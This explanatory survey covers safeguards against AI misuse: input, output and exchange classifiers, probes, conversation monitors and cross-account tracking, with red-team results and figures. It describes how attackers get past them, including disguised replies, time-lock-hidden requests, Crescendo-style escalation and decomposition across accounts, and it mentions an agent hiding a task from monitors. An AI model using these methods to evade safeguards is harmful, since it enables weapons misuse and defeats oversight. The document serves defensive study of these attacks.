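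Attackers can try to get past an output filter by having the model disguise its reply. Anthropic's first system therefore used both an input filter and an output filter, each meant to cover the other's gaps. Anthropic trained the input filter to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt.

The training data for both filters came from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what they should allow and block. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, while purifying restricted chemicals is blocked. The team had a model without refusal training write questions and answers for every item, then translated and paraphrased the results and wrapped them in known jailbreaks. Without the allowed items, a classifier learns to flag anything that mentions chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developer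 edits the list and generates new examples.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, with rewards of up to $15,000. The company estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to succeed, but the team found that a fault in the service had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag. The prototype also refused a great many harmless requests, so its success is weak evidence of what a company could run in practice.

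A later, less strict version did less well. Davies and colleagues report that in a public test of about 3,700 hours, four participants got harmful answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

In the two-filter design, one filter read only the prompt and the other read only the reply. A reply in code words could therefore get past both if the key to the code was in the prompt, and better training couldn't easily fix this.

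### Reading the prompt and the reply together

An exchange classifier closes this gap. The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe in Anthropic's January 2026 study first judges the prompt alone. It then judges the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, using the prompt and any earlier turns as context. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model has to put the scattered pieces of the question together to answer it, and the classifier can then recognise the question.

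The exchange classifier needed no special training. The team took their input classifier and gave it the replies as well. This made the system about 50% more expensive to run, because a mid-sized language model now had to read every reply instead of a smaller one.

Red-teamers then attacked both designs for rewards. An attack counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the two-filter system in about 695,000 queries, and 2 on the exchange classifier in about 226,000. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

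Per query, the exchange classifier failed less than half as often as the other system, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally strong and the 15 failures were spread at random over all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The result fits the theory about why exchange classifiers should do better, but it is weak evidence on its own.

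A classifier also screens only for the harms its developers had in mind. This one covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published a list of which cybersecurity harms Claude Fable 5's classifiers are meant to prevent and which they are not.

### Screening cheaply first

The extra cost mattered because it applied to every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues' next system was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can flag exchanges on weak evidence, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little more computing and the user never notices.

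The first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second, and sent on about a tenth of the traffic. If a full check costs 1, the first stage's share of the bill is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/10} \approx 77\%.$$

The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, though newer and better-optimised models account for a good part of that reduction. The second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't send on, so the team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

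The first stage used most of the compute, so the final system replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a score. The model computes those activations anyway, so the only added work is the formula. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averaged its own score with the probe's. Averaging helped because the two made different mistakes, whereas two ordinary classifiers of different sizes tended to miss the same attacks.

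| System | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Running cost (two filters = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions in detail. Its flag rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% of the 2025 study. However, on the like-for-like figures in the table, it refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, so its main advantage over them is that it is cheaper to run.

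The three designs that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the two filters. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, which is better evidence than any of the single comparisons. The evidence is still rough, because failures found by the same person aren't independent and the rules changed during testing. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes. Those changes probably made the attackers better, in which case the later systems are somewhat stronger than the counts suggest.

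The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that expert red-teamers working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the programme's results therefore reflects who took part and how they worked, as well as the strength of the classifier.

Davies and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. Their automated search found universal jailbreaks of the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. The search took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the final system faced in its red-teaming, and used accounts exempt from bans. They conclude that a defence against such searches has to look at batches of requests as well as single exchanges. This is the most damaging evidence so far against judging each exchange on its own, because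 the attack got past the exchange classifier within single exchanges, without a long conversation or splitting the task.

### How many of the flags are real

A classifier can be right about almost every request and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. The following example is invented. A service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier catches 99 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the harmless requests, that makes 5,000 false alarms, and the share of flags that are real is

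$$\frac{99}{99 + 5{,}000} \approx 2\%.$$

A false-flag rate of 0.38% would produce 38,000 false alarms, and only about 0.3% of flags would mark real attacks. Catching the last attack would hardly change either figure. For half of the flags to mark real attacks, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a fiftieth of 0.05%.

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 10,000 attacks among the 10 million requests, and the same classifier catching 99% of them, about two thirds of the flags would be real. Nobody outside the companies knows the true attack rate, and it surely differs between products, for example between a general chatbot and an interface for security researchers.

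The example also shows why two stages help. A first-stage probe that flagged 5.5% of this traffic would raise 550,000 alarms, far too many to act on, but the second stage would clear about 99% of them before any user noticed.

Given these numbers, a single flagged exchange is enough reason to withhold an answer, but not to decide that the user is an attacker. Blocking one reply is a mild penalty, so blocking 5,000 replies in 10 million may be acceptable if it stops 99 attacks. Banning everyone whose request raised a flag would be indefensible if 98 in 100 of them had done nothing wrong.

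False alarms affect some users more than others. A classifier that looks for biological weapons will mostly raise false alarms for people who ask about biology. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all had the same overall flag rate on ordinary chats. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% across all traffic could be far higher for a virologist.

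One way to soften this is to fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing, as happens when Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards raise a flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Its examples of questions that should now go through include ones about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. If an update can remove that many fallbacks, a large share of the earlier flags must have been on requests that Anthropic thinks the model should answer.

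### Whether filters can work in principle

The failures described so far are those of particular classifiers, and a better classifier might avoid them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball and colleagues argue that some filters must fail however well they are built. Their argument consists mainly of two theorems, one about filters that read prompts and one about filters that read replies.

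The theorem about prompts has four premises:

1. The filter reads the prompt and has no access to the model's weights or activations.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model.
3. Innocent prompts are very varied, and the filter has to let them through.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

These imply that, for at least one model, harmful prompts can be written so that no filter of this kind can tell them from innocent ones.

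A time-lock puzzle is a problem that somebody can set quickly but that takes a fixed, long time to solve. The standard version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can get the answer by squaring $r$ over and over, $t$ times in all, and as far as anyone knows there is no quicker way without the primes, even with many computers working side by side. A person who knows the primes $p$ and $q$ has a shortcut, because they can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$.

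For example, if $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, then $n = 77$. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter gets the same answer by working out that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and that $2^4 = 16$. The shortcut saves little work for ten squarings but nearly all of it for a trillion.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts uses a string of random bits to make its choices. The attacker replaces those bits with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful request that can be unlocked with the puzzle's solution. The replacement looks random to a fast filter, so the resulting prompt looks as innocent as any other. The model, which has more time than the filter, recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request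 and answers it.

No real model does this. Ball and colleagues had to construct one that does, and they admit that its behaviour may look contrived. They reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, would want a filter that works on any model, whatever is inside it, and that a single counterexample rules this out. That is fair, but it means the theorem rules out only a general guarantee for fast filters on prompts. It leaves open whether any particular filter on any particular model has such a hole. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than that.

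The attack by Fairoze and colleagues supplies some of what the theorem lacks, because it works on unmodified commercial models and exploits the same difference in computing power between the filter and the model. They say it has no formal connection to the proof, since a simple cipher isn't guaranteed to take long to decode. Still, the premise that filters are much faster than models describes real services well, so the theorem is a good argument against relying on input filters alone. Fairoze and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend preventing harmful outputs instead.

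#### Classifiers that read replies

An exchange classifier reads the reply as well as the prompt, so the theorem about prompts does not cover it, but the other theorem does. In that theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that there can be a model whose harmful replies no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter sees both the prompt and the reply and uses more computing power than the model.

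This result is less damaging to the exchange view than it sounds because of how the proof defines "harmful". It uses a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and that may take far longer to compute than either of them runs. The constructed model hides a time-lock puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary reply, and the reply counts as harmful under this measure, which is computed by solving the puzzle. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the hard case is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

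Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, restate the proof and interpret it similarly. In their account, the model and the measure of harm communicate through a covert channel, and the theorem needs a task that is hard for the filter but not for the measure. They also prove a result that favours separate filters. If one system is helpful and another reliably recognises harm, a combination that releases only the answers the second approves is both helpful and harmless. All of the difficulty then lies in building the second system, which they expect to need about as much computing power as the first.

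A weapon recipe is relatively easy for a filter to detect, because the attacker has to be able to read it. If a person can extract the recipe from the prompt and reply with modest effort, a filter with the same text and the same effort usually can too. The attacker may still get past the filter by spending hours on decoding when the filter has only a fraction of a second, or by holding a decryption key that appears nowhere in the exchange. Ball and colleagues credit the second possibility to earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues.

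Ball and colleagues' proof uses a model built to disguise its replies without being asked. With a real model, the attacker has to ask for the disguise. An exchange classifier can flag that request or block any reply it can't interpret, though blocking those replies causes more false alarms. Disguising an answer also tends to make it worse. Judging each exchange on its own therefore remains reasonably defensible for recipes and computer code, where an expert can recognise harm on sight. The theorem is a stronger objection for advice whose damage only appears later.

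#### Classifiers that read activations

Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model has. A probe has that access, so neither theorem applies to it. The probe is tiny, but it reads the results of the model's computation, so whether it has enough computing power depends on whether that computation counts. If the model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, the decoding takes place in the activations, and the probe doesn't have to repeat it.

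This gives reason for hope, but it doesn't guarantee that a decoded request will take a form that a simple formula can detect. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues' best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than the best separate classifier of its time but fewer than the smaller one. However, nobody had adapted those attacks to evade the probe.

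The other way to meet both conditions is to let the model judge itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation, and Claude answers with the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The judge is as capable as the model and improves whenever the model does. The assessment also takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens.

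With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes, the 78% measures agreement with it and may not be the share of real misuse that the method finds. The method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

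Self-assessment in this form can't replace a blocking classifier. It runs after the reply, when the user may already have the answer, and a 1% false-positive rate would produce 100,000 false alarms in the hypothetical service with 10 million requests. A model that has just been jailbroken may also misjudge the exchange, because the jailbreak is still in the text it has to assess.

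## The case for judging the whole conversation

An exchange classifier can block only a reply that looks harmful beside its own prompt, and some attackers never need such a reply. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot how banks check a caller's identity, then which security questions customers tend to get wrong, then for a friendly script for a bank's call centre. Someone who trains bank staff might ask for any of these. If the next question is how to keep an elderly customer from hanging up, the four together look like preparation for a scam. (Anthropic's exchange classifier can read earlier turns as context, but its task is still to judge the newest reply.)

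Supporters of judging the whole conversation argue that attackers can spread their intent across several messages so that no single message shows it. They also argue that a model that has gone along with earlier steps is more likely to go along with the next, because its own replies are now part of the text it continues. They conclude that a safeguard should read all the turns together and judge where they lead.

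Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) call safeguards that look at one turn "structurally insufficient" in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks. They sort the attacks by whether the attacker escalates gradually, changes strategy after each reply, explores several branches of a conversation, or splits the harmful task across separate sessions. In tests of the first two methods, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker ordered the steps than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries. If that is right, much of the evidence of an attack lies in the sequence of messages, which a filter on single messages can't detect.

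### Why single-prompt training misses gradual attacks

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked inside a model to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They studied Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers to move towards its target. One of their conversations begins with the military history of a war and ends, in the fourth turn, with how to make an improvised weapon. The last question doesn't mention a weapon and can't be understood without the earlier turns.

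The team attacked two versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, one with standard safety training and one with an added defence called circuit breakers. This defence trains the model to shift its activations away from their usual pattern when it starts a harmful reply, which garbles the output. Each training example contains a single prompt and reply. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% against this defence. Automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful objectives succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the standard model and still in 54.2% against the defended one.

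These rates are rough. The scoring program's results didn't always match the team's definition of success. The team also reports 20 attempts per objective, but 20 attempts can't produce a rate such as 7.1%, so some attempts seem to be missing from the count. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as 3.8% to 54.2%.

To find out why the defence failed, the team trained a probe on the model's activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. It classified more than 99% of new single-turn examples correctly. They then ran the probe on the final harmful reply in each of five successful Crescendo conversations they had written by hand, keeping the reply's wording fixed while varying how many earlier turns were in the model's context. Adding one earlier turn usually sharply reduced the share of the reply that the probe classed as harmful, and adding more tended to reduce it further.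 When the team replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share rose steeply. The activations in a gradual attack therefore resemble those of a harmless reply, so they don't trigger a defence trained on single prompts.

There is weaker evidence that earlier compliance makes the model more willing to comply later. Hiding the model's earlier replies from it made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and made little difference in others. Pasting the whole conversation into one user prompt gave nearly the same result as the real conversation, so the model doesn't need to have agreed to anything earlier, as long as the text is in the prompt.

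The study covers one attack on one small model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the probe may be picking up a difference between short and long inputs other than harm. The study also gives some support to the exchange view, because the final reply usually looked most harmful when the model read it with only the last prompt. The earlier turns made the harm harder to see, so reading more of the conversation helps only if those turns don't mislead the monitor in the same way.

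### Human red-teamers in 2024

A Scale AI study first drew wide attention to this weakness. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to chat with four versions of Llama-3-8B, each with a different defence. The red-teamers worked through 240 harmful tasks. Up to three people could try the same task, and each person had at most 30 minutes for it. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

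The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-turn attacks. On the three defences with public weights, they beat six automated attacks combined by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, even though a task counted as a success for the automated attacks if any of the six worked. On the fourth defence, Cygnet, the reported rate for automated attacks was 0%, and the red-teamers reached 70.4%. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn.

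The experiment used human attackers instead of programs, and it used conversations instead of single turns, so it can't show how much the extra turns contributed. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the rates, and the models they tested had no separate filters. The result does show that a low score on automated single-turn tests is a poor predictor of how a model will do against a person who can keep talking to it.

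Newer small models are still vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, collected 10,389 of these attacks and found that on some topics, models looked safe in single-turn tests but did much worse over several turns. They kept only attacks that had already worked on a set of models, so the collection's high success rates don't show how often an ordinary attempt would work.

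### How conversation monitors work

The simplest conversation monitor rereads the whole transcript at each turn and returns a score, for example from 1 to 10, and the system raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold. Some monitors read only the user's messages, so that they can decide before the model writes anything. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that a single reply from an AI agent can run code or write files before a later check can stop it. However, these monitors can't use evidence that would appear only in the reply.

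Another design keeps a running score and updates it with each new turn. A simple version is

$$c_t = \lambda c_{t-1} + r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the risk of the newest turn, $c_t$ is the running score and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old risk fades. Suppose that every turn has a risk of 0.3 and that $\lambda = 0.8$. The score goes 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89, 1.01, so a threshold of 1 raises a flag at the fifth turn, although no single turn came close to it.

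*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number with a list of 2,048 numbers. A small language model turns each new message into a numerical summary, and a recurrent network, which feeds its last state back into itself, combines the summary with the stored list. Training determines what the network keeps and discards. The final classifier receives both the list and the newest message, so that earlier messages don't mask a blunt request.

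*THRD* (2026) stores a verdict on each reply. The monitor judges a reply after the user has received it and raises the risk score for the next turn if the reply was partly harmful. This check doesn't delay replies, but it can't stop the one that completes the harm. The design assumes that attacks need several partly harmful replies, which gives the monitor time to react.

The most precise design looks for that completing reply. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a monitor called TurnGate that reads the conversation and the reply the model is about to send. It checks whether this reply, added to everything the user already has, would be enough to enable harm. If not, TurnGate lets the reply through, even if the conversation looks suspicious. *TRACE* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rating scale. One level is for conversations that are moving towards harm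 but where a helpful answer to the current question would still be harmless. The next is for disguised requests that nobody could answer helpfully without producing something harmful.

TurnGate is a model with 4 billion parameters that passes or blocks each reply in a conversation. To build its training data, the team had a program hold branching attack conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, labelled the first reply that completed each harmful capability, and added harmless conversations on similar subjects. After training the model to pass or block replies, the team used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the right turn and penalise it for blocking too early, missing the turn or stopping a harmless conversation.

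A monitor can warn the main model about hidden intent instead of blocking, and let that model decide how to answer. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a monitor that does this and reports that it cut attack success by 51.2%.

### Detection, false alarms and delay

The table gives results for TurnGate, DeepContext and a sequential monitor, which is an ordinary language model prompted to reread the conversation after every message. Chen and colleagues proposed inexpensive monitors of this kind in 2025, together with DecomposedHarm, a set of harmful AI-agent tasks split into innocent-looking steps. The results here come from a later test in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026).

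| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 82.3% | 16.6% | 41.4% at the exact turn, 40.9% earlier |
| Sequential monitor | 95.6% | at most 10% | mostly too early |
| DeepContext | 83% | about 3.5% | turn 4.24 on average |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Datasets also define harmful conversations differently. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some count every jailbreak attempt and others count only successful ones.

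#### The sequential monitor

Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful tasks, each with three to thirteen steps designed to look innocent individually, and 583 harmless ones. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every conversation and also served as the monitor. It caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks when it saw only the agent's latest message and 95.6% when it saw the whole transcript, a gain of about 17 points. The monitor may have caught so many without the history because the agent's own messages reveal what it is doing more clearly than the user's requests do.

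The team also checked whether the first flag came at a useful time. In one of their examples, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes on the stolen passwords at message 68. A flag at message 1 would come before there was any reason to stop the agent, and a flag at message 71 would be too late. They therefore count a flag as well timed only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. The full-transcript monitor's first flag was well timed in only 16.6% of harmful conversations. The figure was 49.5% for their best monitor, in which one model quotes suspicious passages and another scores them.

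This standard is somewhat harsh, because the full-transcript monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, and most providers would call that a success. A separate monitor that read the same transcript but rated only the agent's latest action timed its first flag well in 43.3% of harmful conversations and still caught 94.3% of them.

#### TurnGate

Blocking an attacker before any harmful capability is complete does no harm in itself, but it suggests that the monitor is reacting to the subject of the conversation. Such a monitor will also block harmless users. TurnGate blocked one in six of the harmless conversations in its test. Those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower.

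Shen and colleagues also let an attacker back up after a block and try another route. Against TurnGate, this attack succeeded on 26% of tasks after one round of five tries and on just under 68% after five rounds, though every other defence in the test did worse. TurnGate was also weaker outside the subject it was trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

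#### DeepContext

DeepContext comes from Highflame, a company that sells AI security products. Albrethsen and colleagues tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 ordinary conversations. They report that it caught 83% of the jailbreaks and that 86% of its flags were correct, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary conversations. The jailbreaks had a median length of seven turns, so a flag at turn four often leaves time to act. A third of the jailbreaks came from two collections that had also supplied training data. DeepContext had not been trained on those particular conversations, but it had probably learned the style of the collections, and the products it was compared with may not have.

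### The same transcript without stored state

Of the monitors in the table, only DeepContext has to store anything. TurnGate and the sequential monitor work from the transcript, which every request in an ordinary chat already contains. That makes both of them stateless safeguards, so their results are evidence for reading the whole conversation but not for keeping a record of it.

Access to the transcript isn't enough either. Shen and colleagues gave several classifiers the same conversations and candidate replies as TurnGate, and the results were very different.

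| Classifier | Attacks stopped in time | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 21.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a plain instruction | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with a plain instruction | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| TurnGate (Qwen3-4B after training) | 82.3% | 16.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same small model on the same text. Training it on the point at which harm becomes complete nearly tripled the share of attacks it stopped and reduced its false alarms. TurnGate had an advantage, because its training conversations came from the same attack program as the test. Even so, GPT-5.2 is a far larger model, and its 21.3% suggests that size does little to make up for the lack of this training.

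These figures also depend heavily on the choice of test. A monitor that reads only the user's messages, similar to the one Chen and colleagues proposed, stopped 58.8% of these attacks with GPT-5.2 and blocked 35.2% of the harmless conversations. On DecomposedHarm, a similar design caught 94.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The harmless conversations in the TurnGate test are probably much harder to tell from attacks.

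DeepContext's high score may come from its training rather than its stored state. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.84, compared with 0.65 for Granite Guardian and 0.42 for Llama Guard 4 when both read the full transcript. Three of the four language models in that comparison did better when they read only the last five turns, and the fourth did no worse. Albrethsen and colleagues explain that a long harmless opening dilutes the signs of an attack, which fits what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw inside Llama. But DeepContext differs from these models in its training as well as its memory, and the TurnGate results show that training alone can make a large difference.

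*HRGuard* (2026) provides a cleaner test of a cumulative score. It describes a monitor for manipulative relationships in conversations with AI, which can raise a flag based on the newest turn's score, the cumulative score or both. All three versions gave essentially identical results because the attackers' individual turns already scored far above the threshold. The test reapplied the rules to scores from existing conversations, so the figures are approximate. A cumulative score can help only against attackers who keep every turn below the threshold.

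Such attackers may exist. Pramod and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it, while those that were merely given more history missed it. In principle, a monitor could reconstruct that build-up from the transcript at every turn, so the advantage may come from keeping notes at all, regardless of where they are stored.

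### What storage adds

The clearest benefit is lower cost. If each turn adds $L$ tokens, a monitor that rereads the transcript at every one of $T$ turns reads

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{L\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total, while one with a running state reads $LT$. Over 20 turns that is $210L$ against $20L$. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 43 for Llama Guard 4 and 125 for Granite Guardian, though it is also a much smaller model. A provider that caches the computation for earlier turns avoids most of the rereading anyway.

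The evidence that judging the whole conversation gives earlier warning is weak. DeepContext flagged attacks at turn 4.24 on average and Llama Guard 4 at turn 6.09, but each monitor's average covers only the attacks it caught. Qwen3Guard was faster than both, at 3.12, because it caught only 36% of the attacks, probably the most obvious ones. On DecomposedHarm, monitors with no stored state tended to warn too early.

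Storage is hardest to replace when the transcript is incomplete. A caller who supplies the history can delete suspicious turns, and an honest app may drop old turns when a conversation gets too long. A monitor that reads only the last few turns can also miss an attack whose steps are spaced out. A stored score avoids these problems, provided that the service can tell which conversation a request belongs to. The service could also store DeepContext's 2,048 numbers instead of the text, although those are still a record of what somebody discussed.

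### Long conversations and new chats

Innocent conversations also drift. A nurse may ask about normal doses and then about overdoses, and a novelist's plot may get darker with each chapter. In the running-score formula with no fading ($\lambda = 1$), ten turns with a risk of only 0.1 each are enough to reach the threshold of 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the score for such a conversation never gets above 0.5. But fading also helps attackers, because five risk-free turns cut the score to about a third of its value. Chen and colleagues found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into an attack made it harder to recognise.

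Errors accumulate even without a running score, because every turn is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

Real errors aren't independent, since a monitor that tolerates a subject once will probably tolerate it again, so the true figure would be lower.

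The false-alarm rates measured for conversation monitors are too high for automatic blocking. DeepContext flagged 3.5% of ordinary conversations, which had a median of four turns. Anthropic's final classifier flagged 0.05% of queries in production, or roughly 0.2% of conversations of that length. Anthropic's system covers a narrower set of harms, which favours it in this comparison, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 17 times. A monitor with a rate as high as DeepContext's is better suited to choosing which conversations should get a slower, more careful check.

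Monitors also have trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most of the models they tried, monitors told to judge only the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. The flags have some basis, because the user did ask for something harmful, but the agent's refusal left nothing to block.

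The most serious objection is that an attacker can split a task into questions and ask each one in a new conversation. Unless the service can link those conversations, even a perfect conversation monitor would see only one innocent question at a time. Stored state can preserve a link the service already has, such as a shared account, but it can't create one. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, describe TurnGate and DecomposedHarm as favourable cases, because the monitor sees the whole history from which the attacker draws the answers.

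## The case for tracking requests across accounts and traffic

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of information, and ordinary people ask for each of them every day. An attacker opens three accounts, uses each to ask for one piece, and combines the answers on their own computer. Even a perfect judge of single exchanges or conversations would allow all three requests, because most people who send them mean no harm.

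This is a pure decomposition attack, and it is the best argument for tracking requests across accounts and traffic. If the requests are harmful only in combination, a safeguard has to compare them across conversations and accounts to detect the harm.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used the coding agent Claude Code against thirty targets. A separate program split the operation into small jobs that looked like routine security work, such as mapping a system or checking a login. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

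People may also split up a task without trying to hide anything. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he didn't directly ask how to build a bomb.

### How well the attack works

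The attacker usually needs two models. One is weak but runs on the attacker's own computer with its safety training removed, so it doesn't refuse. The other is a strong commercial model that refuses the task as a whole. The weak model splits the task into questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model assembles the answers. The attack is worth the trouble only if the weak model couldn't have done the job alone, so the 2025 study measures what it calls misuse uplift,

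$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of a set of harmful tasks $T$ that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes by itself.

Most older jailbreak tests can't measure this, because weak models can already answer their questions. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They kept only the fifty for which three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to respond, and weak models were wrong in at least four of five runs. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The study first came out in June 2025, and a later revision added GPT-5.

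| Target model | Asked directly | Best single-turn attack | Multi-turn attack (Crescendo) | Best decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

The figures are shares of questions answered correctly. Decomposition made by far the largest difference against GPT-5, which was the hardest of these models to jailbreak. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did worse than an ordinary jailbreak. Splitting a question loses some of its context, so it helps only when the model won't answer the whole question. Splitting lowered the score on a set of questions that models answer freely. If providers keep making models harder to jailbreak, attackers will have more reason to use decomposition.

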